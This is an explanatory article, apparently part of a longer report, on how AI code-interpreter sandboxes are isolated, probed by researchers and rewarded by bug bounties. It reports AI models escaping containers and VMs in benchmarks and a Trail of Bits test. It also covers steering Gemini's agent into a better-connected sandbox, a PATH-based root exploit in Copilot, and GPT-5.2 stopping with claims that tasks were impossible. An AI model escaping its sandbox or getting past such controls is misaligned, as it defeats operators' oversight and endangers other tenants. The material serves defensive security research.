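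Suppose Linux has a flaw in how it handles one unusual option for opening files, and a program can use that option to take over the kernel.

### An ordinary container

When code in a container tries to open a spreadsheet, its system call goes directly to the host's kernel, which also serves the host's programs and every other container on the machine. The kernel looks for the file only in the part of the file system visible to that container. If the file is there and the account running the code has permission, the kernel opens it.

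A program in a container calls the kernel directly, and the kernel itself enforces the container's restrictions. Namespaces limit which files, processes and network connections the program can see. Control groups cap its memory and processor time, and a filter called seccomp can reject whole kinds of system call.

The same kernel therefore has to handle a hostile program's requests and restrict what it can do. A program that exploits the imaginary flaw takes over the host's kernel directly and is no longer bound by the restrictions. gVisor's introduction for security researchers describes such a program as "only one system call away from host compromise". *Tracekit Box*, a 2026 paper on running AI agents in small virtual machines, notes that a kernel bug that affects one container affects all of them.

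A stricter filter leaves an attacker fewer system calls to try. This works when the operator knows exactly which calls a program needs, but a filter for a general-purpose interpreter has to allow most of the kernel's calls.

Some escapes don't need a kernel flaw. The operator may have given the container write access to a folder on the host, or to the control interface of the software that starts containers. Changing the setting fixes this. The runtime, the program that sets up each container, can also have flaws. Because it has extensive rights on the host, a flaw in it can be as serious as one in the kernel, and the operator needs to install an update to fix it.

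### gVisor

gVisor intercepts the call before the host's kernel can carry it out and passes it to a component called the Sentry. To the host's kernel, the Sentry is an ordinary program with few rights. To the code in the sandbox, it acts as the kernel. Its developers rewrote Linux's handling of files, memory, processes and networks in Go, a language that prevents most memory errors.

The Sentry normally can't open files on the host. It sends a request to the Gofer, a companion process with slightly more rights, which opens the spreadsheet and returns a descriptor that the Sentry uses to read the data. Operators can loosen this arrangement so that the Sentry opens files itself, or tighten it so that the Gofer also does all the reading and writing.

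The Sentry handles many other calls without involving the host. For example, when a program requests its own process number, the Sentry looks it up in a table it keeps for that sandbox.

The host's kernel still receives some system calls, but the Sentry makes them, and gVisor's security model limits them to a short list. The sandboxed program can't choose their exact arguments. If it tries to exploit the imaginary flaw, the unusual option reaches only the Sentry, whose code is different and unlikely to contain the same mistake.

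To escape, an attacker would normally have to take over the Sentry through one flaw and then attack the host's kernel through another, using only the system calls the Sentry may make. The Sentry and the host's kernel share no code. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found flaws in gVisor's network code. According to the gVisor project, an attacker who took over the Sentry through such a flaw would still have to attack the host's kernel.

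### A Firecracker microVM

In a microVM, Python's call goes to the VM's own Linux kernel, known as the guest kernel. The guest kernel finds the spreadsheet on a virtual disk, which is usually a large file on the host. If the guest kernel has read that part of the disk recently, the data may still be in its memory, in which case the host does nothing.

Otherwise the guest kernel has to ask for the data. Abdollahi and colleagues describe the standard method, called virtio:

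1. A driver in the guest sets aside some memory for the answer and adds a description of the request to a queue that the host can also read.
2. The driver signals the virtual device.
3. The device's code, which in Firecracker's case runs in a program on the host, reads the request and fetches the data from the file that holds the virtual disk.
4. It writes the data into the memory set aside and signals the driver, and the guest kernel passes the data to Python.

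The guest kernel handles the request to open the spreadsheet and requests only certain disk blocks from the host, so the unusual option never reaches the host. The guest kernel is also Linux and may well have the imaginary flaw. If it does, the attacker gains full control of the microVM but is still inside it.

To escape the guest, an attacker needs a flaw in the outside code that handles the guest's requests. That code includes Firecracker, which is a virtual machine monitor, and KVM, the part of the host's kernel that runs virtual machines. *SideKernel* (2026), which describes a microVM sandbox for coding agents, argues that the host's kernel is out of reach and that an attacker would have to escape through the monitor.

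That is broadly right, but a case from the same year is an exception. In August 2026 the hosting company Vercel offered $1 million in prizes for breaking its sandbox, which uses Firecracker. *PwnEscape*, by Yibelo, describes the only finding that Vercel rated critical. The flaw was in the host's Linux networking code, which processed data from the guest. At first it exposed small pieces of the host's memory, and the researchers later turned it into a full escape on their own KVM system. The fix had to be made in Linux, and Vercel warned other affected providers.

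### Why the size of the virtual machine matters

An ordinary virtual machine also has its own kernel, but its monitor usually imitates many more devices than Firecracker does. *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, shows how much difference those extra devices can make. One of the company's engineers told GPT 5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, to escape from a virtual machine run by QEMU, a general-purpose monitor.

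After about an hour, the model crashed the host while testing an attack on a kernel flaw disclosed a few weeks earlier. The engineer installed the available updates, but the model then escaped by combining two flaws in a networking library. Both flaws were public, but Debian 12, the host's version of Linux, had not shipped the fixes. The engineer then built QEMU and the library from their latest source code, and the model escaped again using four flaws, three of them previously unknown.

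The same model did not escape Firecracker, but it crashed the host through kernel flaws that Linux's developers had already fixed. Trail of Bits thinks it might have escaped with more time. This was one engineer's test on one machine, so it can't show how likely an escape is. A crash would also be serious for a provider because it would end every session on that host.

### WebAssembly

WebAssembly is a format for compiled programs, first designed for web browsers. A WebAssembly program can't make system calls. A language runtime gives the program a block of memory to work in and a list of functions it may call. Abdollahi and colleagues group WebAssembly with gVisor because both run untrusted code under the control of an ordinary program.

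To analyse the spreadsheet this way, the provider needs a version of Python compiled to WebAssembly. When the buyer's program opens the file, Python calls a function that the runtime supplies. The runtime checks whether the operator has granted access to the file's folder and, if so, opens the file on the host. The operator can instead keep the spreadsheet in memory and give the program no access to the host's files.

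An attacker can't use the imaginary flaw here unless the runtime passes the unusual option on to the host's kernel. The attacker would look instead for a flaw in the runtime that lets the program reach beyond its block of memory, such as an error in how the runtime translates WebAssembly into the processor's own instructions. Exploiting that flaw would give the attacker the rights of the runtime's process. Placing the runtime in a container or virtual machine limits what the attacker can do with those rights.

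### What the isolation costs

| Design | Code that handles the opening of the file | What the sandbox shares with the host | What an escape requires | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | The host's kernel | The whole kernel, apart from calls that the filter blocks | One flaw in the kernel or container runtime, or an unsafe setting | Very little |
| gVisor | The Sentry, normally with the Gofer | A short list of system calls | Normally a flaw in the Sentry and another in the host's kernel | Slower system calls, and some programs behave differently |
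| Firecracker microVM | The guest kernel | Virtual devices and the host code behind them | A flaw in Firecracker, KVM or other host code that handles the guest's data | Memory and starting time for a second kernel |
| WebAssembly | The language runtime | The functions that the runtime offers | A flaw in the runtime, or access that the operator should not have granted | Programs and packages need a WebAssembly version |

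All four designs also share the host's processor.

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for running AI agents securely, notes that gVisor slows programs that make many system calls. Adding up 412 orders takes few calls once the table is in memory, so the buyer would hardly notice the slowdown. Installing a package with thousands of small files takes many more.

Because gVisor rewrites parts of Linux, some programs also won't run as they should. In *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent*, Tan, Liu and Chen (2026) compared gVisor with ordinary containers on 74,379 programming tasks. The tasks passed their tests 86.78 percent of the time in ordinary containers and 85.18 percent in gVisor. After the engineers tracked down the differences and made fixes, gVisor's pass rate rose to 86.91 percent.

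The engineers conclude that gVisor now barely reduces correctness in their system. However, they measured the improvement on the same tasks they had used to find the problems. For a provider whose users bring new programs every day, the earlier gap of 1.6 percentage points may be a better estimate. Some of the failures came from problems outside gVisor. In one case, two parts of a build process interfered with each other. This also happened in ordinary containers, but gVisor's slower calls made it more frequent.

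A microVM host has to set aside memory and start a full kernel for each sandbox. gVisor's developers call virtual machines the "gold standard of workload isolation" but consider this overhead high. *Tracekit Box* chose Firecracker anyway because it starts fast enough to give every job its own virtual machine. Tan and colleagues chose gVisor partly because it runs inside ordinary rented virtual machines, whereas they say microVMs need physical servers, which cost more. Such differences become large for operators like Tencent, which starts millions of gVisor sandboxes a day.

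WebAssembly's main limitation is the software it can't run. Shell commands, ordinary Linux programs and the C code in many Python packages don't work until somebody converts them. WebAssembly could suit a service that only draws charts, but it would be a poor fit for ChatGPT's sandbox, where Willison found a shell and ten more programming languages in January 2026.

### What gVisor leaves to other defences

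gVisor's developers designed it mainly to keep flaws in the host's kernel away from untrusted code. Its security model is unusually clear about what remains.

One gap is the route to the host mentioned earlier, a badly secured service that the sandbox can reach over the network. Every system call involved may be legitimate. The security model states that "A sandbox is not a substitute for a secure architecture," and closing this gap requires restricting the network, fixing the service, or both.

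gVisor also does little to protect against side channels, which reveal data indirectly, for example through small differences in how long the processor takes to read from memory. gVisor intercepts system calls, but a program's ordinary calculations run directly on the processor, so it relies on the host's kernel and the hardware for this protection.

Virtual machines don't automatically close this gap. gVisor's documentation mentions a processor flaw that let code in one virtual machine attack another running on the same processor core at the same time. It advises operators to keep the host's kernel and firmware up to date and follow the hardware makers' guidance.

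gVisor also relies on the host's control groups to stop a program from using up memory or processor time. If the operator hasn't set a limit, the supplier's booby-trapped forecast with its five billion rows could slow down other sandboxes on the host.

A flaw outside the Sentry, in the software that starts containers, could cause a container to start without gVisor. gVisor also doesn't protect files inside a sandbox from hostile code running there, so its developers advise giving each customer a separate sandbox.

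### Can AI models escape from containers?

SandboxEscapeBench, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) benchmark mentioned earlier, tests how well ordinary containers hold code in. Marchand and colleagues built 18 tasks, each with a known weakness they deliberately included. Four weaknesses are in orchestration, the software that manages containers across machines. Eight are in the runtime or its settings, and six are in the kernel or in how the container is separated from it.

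Each container ran inside a virtual machine that served as the host, so a model that escaped the container was still confined to the virtual machine. The model usually had root in the container and was told to escape, but was not told which weakness was present. It succeeded if it read a particular file on the host.

The researchers gave each model five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Many attempts cost around $1. The researchers later tested newer models with up to 100 million tokens.

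| Model | Token limit per attempt | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5 million | 27% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.5 million | 18% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.5 million | 16% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | 64% |

The figures for the last three models come from their failed attempts, which numbered 14, 31 and 32 out of 90. GPT-5.4 Pro was also tested, but server errors cut short 11 of its attempts, which makes its rate harder to interpret.

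An expert rated the tasks from 1 to 5 by how long they would take a security professional. The easiest take less than ten minutes and involve settings that no careful operator would choose but that do occur in practice. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 did well on these and succeeded in 40 percent of attempts at level 3. They never succeeded at levels 4 and 5, where most tasks would take a professional about one to two hours.

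Mythos Preview, announced less than five months after Opus 4.5 came out, in April 2026, solved every task at least once in five attempts. Part of the difference comes from the token limit, which was 40 times higher for the newer models, and success generally rose with the number of tokens. The table therefore doesn't show how much better Mythos Preview would have done under the original limit.

The scores also depend on whether a model keeps working on the task. GPT-5.2 did worse than the older GPT-5, and in 92.3 percent of its failed attempts it stopped before using up its tokens. Its output often included a claim that the task was impossible or a request for authorisation. A low score may therefore mean that the model stopped early, and a different prompt or a more persistent model could produce a higher one.

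All 14 of Mythos Preview's failures ended with a broken sandbox. The researchers counted 75 such breakdowns across the newer models, and in 18 of them the virtual machine acting as the host stopped responding. They scored these as failures because a crash attracts attention and ends the attack. If a real host crashed this way, other tenants would still lose their sessions.

While developing the benchmark, the researchers also found four unintended escape routes. In two, a model used the virtual machine's default login details over the network. In the other two, it used an easier kernel flaw than the one the task was about. The login route is the kind of risk described in gVisor's security model. Replacing the container with gVisor would not have closed it as long as the sandbox could still reach the login service.

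### How far do the results apply?

The benchmark measures what a model can do once a weakness exists, not how often providers leave such weaknesses in place. According to AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, every successful escape in the first round used a flaw that was already public. The institute keeps a separate set of tasks private. No defenders were watching, so the models didn't need to hide.

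No task requires a model to break gVisor or a microVM, so the results provide little evidence about the security of either. Marchand and colleagues note that the largest providers typically use one of the two. The results apply most directly to developers and any providers who run agents in plain Docker containers. The researchers advise developers to treat plain Docker isolation as insufficient by default.

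The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises on computer security, says ordinary containers are generally not a strong security boundary on their own, according to Marchand and colleagues' summary of its guidance. The NCSC recommends a virtual machine as the bare minimum, with a container inside it to remove network access and other privileges that the code doesn't need.

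If a provider puts 50 customers' containers in one virtual machine, an attacker who breaks out of one container reaches the kernel that serves the other 49, although the virtual machine still protects the physical server. Giving customers the same protection from one another would require a separate virtual machine for each. A provider that runs many gVisor sandboxes in one rented virtual machine, as Tencent's engineers describe, relies on gVisor to keep those sandboxes apart.

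### Patching a shared kernel in 2026

Updating the software would have removed most of the benchmark's kernel and runtime flaws. But AI has made new flaws much cheaper to find. In November 2026, *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had built working attacks on 948 distinct flaws in the Linux kernel, at about $1,280 each. Each attack gave an ordinary program root access. According to *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel security issues* (Fadilpašić, 2026), about a third of the flaws were already under public discussion.

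Many of those flaws may be out of reach from inside a container, because filters block the calls involved or the host doesn't use the affected feature. But an attacker may need only one, and if even one in a hundred were reachable, there would be nine to choose from.

A kernel can be unsafe even after years of use. *AI Uncovers a 15-Year-Old Linux Kernel Root Vulnerability Hidden Since 2011* (Whittaker, 2026) describes a flaw that the security company Nebula Security found with its AI system. An ordinary user could exploit it to become root in about five seconds, with a reported success rate of 97 percent. The researchers said it could also allow escapes from containers.

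Once Linux's developers publish a fix, attackers can learn where the flaw was from the change to the source code. But most operators wait for the company or project behind their version of Linux to package the fix. The Hacker News' *Linux Kernel TCP Flaw With 9.8 CVSS Score Affects Ubuntu, Red Hat* (2026) reported in October that Ubuntu and Red Hat Enterprise Linux, two widely used versions, still lacked fixes for a flaw that Anthropic said it had exploited. Trail of Bits had the same problem with Debian 12 and now considers fast updates a requirement.

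A provider that runs ordinary containers therefore has to treat almost any reachable kernel flaw as urgent. Installing a new kernel usually means restarting the host, which ends the containers on it. Code interpreter sessions are often short, so the provider can send new sessions to updated hosts, wait for the old sessions to finish, and then restart the remaining hosts. If no session lasts more than four hours, the wait adds at most four hours to the update.

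With gVisor or microVMs, many flaws in the host kernel are less urgent to patch because sandboxed code can't reach the affected part. Flaws in KVM or in networking code that handles a guest's data remain urgent for microVMs. Fast patching would not have stopped the attack on Vercel's kind of sandbox because no fix existed when the researchers found the flaw.

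## How do researchers examine a sandbox, and what do they count as a finding?

Outside researchers usually can't see a provider's hosts, patches or container settings. They have the same access as any customer, so they run code in the sandbox the provider gives them and infer from the results what surrounds it. Some also rent and study the sandbox product that a chatbot uses, as researchers did with Copilot's.

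Researchers count a discovery as a finding if it shows that the sandbox allows something the provider meant to prevent, or contains something the provider meant to keep private. Running a program isn't enough, because providers let anyone do that. Researchers ask a series of questions to decide whether they have a finding, and many discoveries that look alarming turn out to be harmless.

### Did the code really run?

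A chatbot can write text that looks like a program's output without running anything. The 2024 terms of OpenAI's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, excluded reports in which the model only simulated a computer running code.

Researchers can check whether code ran by asking for a result the model can't guess. The average in the buyer's spreadsheet is a poor test because a model might arrive at $240 without running a program. A cryptographic hash, a long number calculated from every byte of the file, is much better. If the researcher's own computer produces the same hash, some program did process that file. The chatbot could still make up its next answer, so each important result needs its own check. Some services also let users edit the code and see its raw output, so they don't have to rely on the model to report it.

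Other output is harder to check. hCaptcha's *Research* (2026) describes tests of Google's API for its Gemini models. After the testers deliberately triggered an error, the service returned what looked like another user's data analysis. They had sent nothing about coding, and a web search found no identical text that the model might have memorised.

But the analysis contradicted itself. It loaded a module that does not exist and made predictions with a model whose training had apparently failed. It also gave the dimensions of a table that would have filled about 47 gigabytes of memory, yet showed no memory error until a later step. Google could not reproduce the problem and concluded that the language model might have invented the text. The contradictions make that explanation more likely, although, as hCaptcha points out, a real document pieced together from several runs could contain them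 too. Google could search its records of what users had sent for the text, which outsiders can't do.

Invented flaws have also become a burden for the people who read reports. Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*, writes that Google temporarily stopped accepting reports about its products through its open-source bug bounty after a sharp rise in automated submissions, many of which it considered invalid. Google had already warned in March that some AI-generated reports described hallucinated bugs.

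### What can the code touch?

After confirming that the output is real, the researcher checks which account runs the code. A provider that uses gVisor or a microVM may allow root on purpose, because it relies on that outer layer as the stronger boundary. The account therefore matters mainly for judging other findings, since a flaw that only root can exploit is much more serious if every user has root than if nobody does.

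The researcher then checks which files the code can read, which it can change and which are shared with anyone else. Read access matters if the files contain keys, internal code or another person's data, while write access matters if changes affect anything beyond the session. In 2024, edits to ChatGPT's web server had no effect beyond the session.

To test whether sessions share anything, the researcher leaves a harmless file in a folder in one session and looks for it in another. If the file doesn't appear, that folder probably isn't shared, but something else might be. In Check Point's demonstration, data passed between accounts through a shared package service, even though the accounts had separate sandboxes.

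The researcher next checks which services respond when code in the sandbox tries to contact them. Some must respond for the sandbox to receive code and return results, so the researcher tests whether they will also carry out requests that the user has no right to make. A failed connection is harder to interpret than a successful one, because the provider may have blocked it, the service may have been down, or the sandbox may have been unable to look up the service's address. Trying several kinds of connection helps to distinguish these causes.

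### What has the provider promised, and whose data is at risk?

The same behavior can be a serious flaw in one product and a feature in another. In an ordinary ChatGPT conversation, for example, a direct connection to an outside website would contradict OpenAI's documentation, but in ChatGPT Work it is normal.

A provider's bug bounty terms are sometimes the clearest statement of what it intends. In *OpenAI Public Bug Bounty*, Willison found OpenAI's terms significantly more useful than its official documentation of the interpreter. OpenAI had listed what a program sees from inside the sandbox, including a kernel version dated 2016, to stop people from mistaking the sandbox for one of its servers. The host wasn't necessarily out of date, because a user-space kernel can report a different version from the host's.

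A researcher also has to reproduce the result. A wrong file permission will usually give the same result every time, but an attack that depends on the model's choices may not. OpenAI requires that an attack on a user's agent work at least half the time, which is hard to confirm with only a few tries. An attack that works 30 percent of the time has about a 15 percent chance of succeeding at least five times in ten tries, but a less than 1 percent chance of succeeding at least 20 times in 40.

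A finding's severity depends largely on whose data it could expose. A program that reads the researcher's own spreadsheet harms no one, but reading a stranger's even once may be enough for the provider to act. Many findings fall between these cases, and the provider has to judge how serious they are, as Microsoft and Amazon Web Services have both done with sandbox reports.

### What did the Gemini study find?

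Roni Carta and Justin Gardner went through most of these questions at a Google hacking event in Las Vegas in 2024. Google gave them early access to a new version of its Gemini chatbot and documentation of the new features. Carta's account, which Lupin & Holmes published in March 2025, is unusually informative because Google's security team helped interpret the results.

Gemini could run Python in a gVisor sandbox when the user pressed a button, and users could replace the model's code with their own, so Carta and Gardner knew the output came from a real program. They chose not to attack gVisor because it had several layers of defence, they knew of nobody who had escaped from it, and an escape would have been a different kind of project. Someone on Google's security team had suggested looking inside the sandbox for information that shouldn't be there.

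The sandbox had no shell, only a version of Python that Google had built for it. The researchers searched its files and found a 579-megabyte program. Every attempt to connect to the outside failed, so they copied the program out through the sandbox's ordinary output and examined it on their own computers.

It contained source code from Google's internal repository, including code for sending requests to services such as Google Flights. Google's security team had approved the code for public exposure before launch, but had left in place an old safeguard meant to detect attempts to print it. The safeguard suggested that Google wanted to keep the code secret, and an outsider who didn't know about the approval would probably have reported the code as a leak.

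The program also contained definitions of data structures, and these were a real finding. Such a definition lists the fields in a record but not their contents. For the buyer's spreadsheet, the fields might be order number, date and total. Some of the leaked definitions described the categories Google uses to classify user data, and others concerned credentials and permissions. The definitions contained no user data and gave no access to any account, but they could help an attacker understand Google's internal systems, and Google treats them as highly confidential.

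The cause was an automated build step that adds security definitions whenever it detects that a program may need them to enforce internal rules. This program didn't need them. Google had carefully reviewed the contents of the sandbox, but the build step still put something confidential into it. A provider can reduce this kind of risk by inspecting the finished program as well as its source code.

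### Did the agent's sandbox have more access?

Carta and Gardner had also noticed that Gemini's sandboxes did not all have the same tools. When a user asked for the earliest flight to New York, Gemini's agent planned the task, wrote a program and started a sandbox where the program could call Google Flights. The sandbox behind the button had the same communication channels, but no program was listening at the other end.

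Working with Google's security team, the researchers tried to influence the agent's planning so that it would run their code in its own, better connected sandbox. This worked occasionally, depending partly on the randomness in the model's output. They also learned from the definitions they had found how to write valid messages to the tools, so their code could call a tool directly.

The most serious potential flaw involved a message handler that looked as if it might read files on Google's internal infrastructure. The researchers expected Google to give the flaw its highest priority if sandboxed code could reach the handler. They could not check this themselves because the attack was so hard to repeat. Google's team investigated and found that sandboxed code could not call the handler.

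Google treats code in the sandbox as untrusted, runs its safety checks outside the sandbox and filters every tool call. So when the researchers reached the agent's sandbox, they gained access to some extra tools but could not bypass those checks or reach internal files. Carta still thinks the approach has potential. Code can trigger actions more reliably than a written request can, combine several tools in complicated ways, and perhaps tamper with what a tool returns. The tests were limited and did not show any of this causing harm.

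### What does a failed search show?

The blogger who explored ChatGPT's sandbox in June 2024 asked similar questions and found no escape. This is useful evidence that the sandbox worked as OpenAI intended in the ways the blogger tested, but weaker evidence that no escape existed. One person exploring over several sessions can try only a few routes, and the most valuable flaws are usually ones nobody has thought to look for.

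A correct negative result can also become outdated. By January 2026, ChatGPT's sandbox could reach the package service that Check Point later used, but a researcher relying on the blogger's failed connection attempts from 2024 would not have examined that service.

### Can a test suite do the same work?

A provider that changes its sandbox every few weeks can't commission a new manual study each time. In *SandboxEval*, Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues (2025) turned many of the same questions into 51 short Python tests. They designed the tests for people who evaluate AI models and must run the code those models write. They tried them on Dyff, an open-source evaluation platform that runs untrusted code in gVisor, under an ordinary account and with almost all network traffic blocked.

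| What the tests attempt | Number of tests | Result on Dyff |
|---|---|---|
| Read details of the system | 10 | Seven succeeded, including reading environment variables |
| Explore folders | 6 | Succeeded within the container |
| Read file owners, permissions and other attributes | 3 | Succeeded |
| Read, change or run files, or alter their permissions | 17 | Code could write in only two system folders and could not change owners or permissions there |
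| Communicate with the outside | 8 | All failed |
| Exhaust resources, become root, damage or shut down the system | 7 | All failed |

The most useful discovery was in the environment variables, the settings a program receives when it starts. They included keys and network addresses, which prompted a review of whether the code needed them. A key might give access to something important or to nothing, so finding one is a reason for an engineer to investigate, but doesn't establish how severe the problem is.

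The other successes were mostly harmless. For example, the tests found 5,901 writable files, but the writable folders held only temporary files and information about the user's own processes. Rabin and colleagues confirmed that none of the folders offered an easy way to manipulate the host.

They also ran tests directly on a researcher's laptop, where every kind of outside communication and attempts to restart or shut down the machine succeeded. This makes the Dyff results more convincing, because it shows that those tests work when nothing blocks them.

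Some of the other failures are less certain, because the suite records a test as "denied" if it returns anything other than the expected result. A test that fails for an unrelated reason therefore looks the same as one that the sandbox blocked. To avoid doing real damage, the researchers checked whether the code had permission to change a file instead of changing it, and they inferred from the blocked network that a flood of web requests would fail. They note that these substitutes indicate risk but do not guarantee what the real action would do.

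The team first tried having AI models write the tests. Three small models from the Code Llama family produced syntactically valid code only 16.47 percent of the time, or 40.13 percent after the researchers removed the explanations mixed in with it. Much of the valid code still didn't run properly, so the researchers wrote the final tests by hand. Today's models are far better programmers, so this result is little evidence of whether they could write such a suite.

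### Where each method falls short

SandboxEval would probably have reported that code in Gemini's sandbox could read the 579-megabyte program. It could not have shown that some definitions in the program were confidential while the source code beside them was approved. Telling them apart took people who knew what Google considers secret, and even they needed Google's help.

A suite is better at routine checks. A person may overlook one key among dozens of settings, or forget to repeat a network test after an update. A suite can run after every change and compare the results with the previous ones. However, it can find only the kinds of problems its authors thought to test for. SandboxEval checks permissions and settings and has no test that attacks gVisor itself, so a good result on Dyff doesn't show that gVisor is free of flaws.

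The suite also suits a provider or developer better than an outside researcher, because some of its tests fill a disk or attempt a shutdown. The system's owner can choose to run them, but a customer who did so on a hosted chatbot could interrupt other people's work and would probably break the rules of the provider's bounty programme.

### What do bounty programmes pay for?

OpenAI's July 2024 terms excluded code execution inside the sandbox. They also excluded getting the model to write malicious code or otherwise bypassing its refusals, unless the result had a further security effect that OpenAI could verify directly. OpenAI reasoned that problems with a model's behaviour are rarely separate bugs that an engineer can fix one at a time.

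The programme that OpenAI opened in March 2026 covers some of what this left out, such as prompt injection against another person's agent. It still excludes general ways of getting past refusals, although OpenAI sometimes runs private programmes for particular dangers, such as biological misuse. Staff can move a report between the two public programmes, so a researcher who chooses the wrong one doesn't necessarily lose the reward.

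OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) announced that the maximum reward would rise from $20,000 to $100,000. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that since November 2026 a critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can earn up to $30,000 before bonuses. An exceptional one can still earn $100,000, or as much as $172,000 with bonuses. Pogorelec mentions no change to the exclusion of sandboxed code. OpenAI now pays extra for good reports and values a reliable demonstration that isolates the flaw and shows when an attacker could use it and what harm it would do.

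Under its general bounty rules as of February 2025, Google similarly counted running a script on the web domains it uses to isolate untrusted content as a bug only if the researcher could show an effect on sensitive user data. But it offered up to $100,000 for escaping the sandbox behind Gemini, according to Lupin & Holmes.

That $100,000 offer dates from the time of the Gemini study and may no longer stand. Google has since created a separate bounty for its AI products. According to SecurityWeek, the new bounty covers attacks that change a victim's account or data, leak sensitive information without the user's approval, or manipulate a victim's AI environment in a lasting way. Google divides the products into three tiers, with the Gemini apps in the highest.

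A report of a real flaw can also fall outside a bounty's scope. In February 2026 the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes researchers' discoveries to software makers, reported a way around a sandbox in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The flaw let an attacker run code with the current user's rights, so it probably concerned the user's own computer rather than a hosted interpreter. OpenAI reproduced the behaviour in April but rejected the report a week later as out of scope, saying the flaw was not in the default version of the product.

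### Permission, test accounts and disclosure

Testing someone else's computers without permission can be a crime, even if the tester means well. Bounty programmes therefore offer a safe harbour, a promise of protection for researchers who follow the rules. In its terms, OpenAI authorised tests only on listed systems and told researchers not to disrupt services, destroy data or violate anyone's privacy.

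A provider can authorise tests only of systems it controls. Google, for example, did not authorise tests of applications that its cloud customers run, but those customers could authorise tests of their own applications. A sandbox escape may lead into another company's systems, and permission to test the chatbot doesn't automatically cover those.

OpenAI also required researchers to use only their own accounts unless it had agreed otherwise. To test an attack on another user, a researcher can open two accounts, one for the attacker and one for the victim, and put invented documents in the victim's account. If a flaw unexpectedly exposed someone else's data, the researcher had to stop, report it immediately and delete every copy.

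This protects customers, but it also limits what an outside study can establish. The researcher can show that one test account could read another's files. Only the provider can check its records to find out how many real customers were exposed, or whether an attacker had already used the flaw, because the rules bar researchers from looking at that data.

After reporting a flaw, the researcher normally keeps the details private while the provider repairs it, a practice called coordinated disclosure. OpenAI asked researchers to wait for its approval before publishing and aimed to give that approval within 90 days of the report. It withdrew the safe harbour from anyone who used threats or extortion. Carta's published account of the Gemini study describes the leaked definitions but leaves out their contents for legal reasons.

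Coordination can break down when the two sides disagree about whether there is anything to fix. After the vendor rejected the Codex report, the Zero Day Initiative replied that it did not accept rewards anyway and asked when the vendor would fix the flaw. Four days later, 52 days after its first report, it told the vendor it intended to publish the flaw as a zero-day, meaning a flaw with no available fix.

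## What does control of the sandbox expose, and what does it leave out of reach?

Code in a sandbox usually runs under an ordinary account, and a further flaw may let an attacker become root. This makes little difference to the security of the buyer's spreadsheet, because the ordinary account must already be able to read and change the file for the service to work. Root access also lets the attacker reach files and programs that the ordinary account can't touch. How useful these are to the attacker depends on what the provider left in the sandbox.

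| Item | Where it normally is | How outsiders know |
|---|---|---|
| Uploaded files and files the code creates | Inside | Providers document it |
| Scripts that receive and run the code | Inside | Researchers have read them |
| Installed packages | Inside | The code uses them |
| Cloud credentials | Inside if the developer attaches an execution role | The cloud provider documents it |
| Model weights | Outside | Inferred from the sandbox's size and the programs running in it |
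| Other users' sessions | Outside | Partly documented, partly inferred from failed attempts to reach them |
| Conversation text | Outside, unless the model copies it into a program | Inferred from the messages that reach the sandbox |
| Connected accounts | Outside, unless the model copies data from them | Inferred from the chatbot's separate tools |

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copied them could run the model without its owner. A leading model's weights fill hundreds of gigabytes or more, while ChatGPT's sandbox had one gigabyte of memory in 2024. *How we Rooted Copilot* (Bernard, 2025) describes the sandbox behind Microsoft's Copilot as running mainly a notebook server and a program that extracts text from documents, neither of which is a language model.

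ChatGPT's standing instructions are text that the model receives with the conversation, separate from the files in its sandbox. Root access to the sandbox therefore doesn't help a user obtain them, and getting the model to repeat them reveals nothing about the sandbox. Some reports conflate the two, including Dark Reading's *ChatGPT Exposes Its Instructions, Knowledge & OS Files*, which treats them as parts of one leak.

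For Copilot, there is fairly direct evidence that the sandbox does not receive the text of the conversation. Bernard examined the program that receives code for the sandbox and saw one of the messages sent to it, which contained only the code to run.

The evidence that other users' sessions are out of reach comes largely from failed attempts. In *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate*, Lahav (2026) reports trying and failing to contact other Copilot sessions, both on the same account and on different ones. Lahav could not reach the internet either. These attempts covered only the routes available from inside the sandbox, and Lahav later reached the host by another route.

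### Root in Copilot's container

Microsoft added a live Python sandbox to the business version of Copilot in April 2025 without announcing it. Bernard's team at Eye Security, a European security company, explored it. Code ran under an ordinary account in a group whose members may act as root, but the container lacked the program they would normally use to do so.

The team became root through a helper script that kept the notebook server running. Most of Microsoft's helper programs dropped root privileges when they started, but this script kept them for part of its work. It called a standard tool by name, without its full path, so Linux searched a list of folders for it. The ordinary account could write to a folder early in that list, so a program placed there under the tool's name would run as root.

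Anyone who could run code in the sandbox could exploit the flaw, but it affected only the container. A provider can fix this kind of flaw by using the tool's full path or by stopping the ordinary account from writing to the folder.

Bernard said root access gained them "Absolutely nothing!" Root's home folder was empty, the logs held nothing interesting, and escaping the container looked impossible because Microsoft had patched every known way out. Writing on the blog mbgsec (2025), a security researcher praised Microsoft's "very good hygiene".

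According to Eye Security's timeline, the team reported the flaw to Microsoft on April 18, 2025. Microsoft told the team on July 25 that it had fixed the flaw, and it closed the case as moderate severity. Eye Security published its account the same day. Microsoft paid bounties only for flaws it rated important or critical, so the team received a public acknowledgement but no money.

### Does root in a disposable container matter?

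Commenters on the forum Hacker News argued about the finding in a thread also called *How We Rooted Copilot* (2025). Willison wrote that the container was still secure, so root let attackers do little more than damage a container that only they could use. Another commenter, n2d4, expected there were more ways to become root and thought it would be silly for Microsoft to pay for each one when none was dangerous. Others objected to the title because the researchers had become root in a temporary sandbox, not in Copilot itself.

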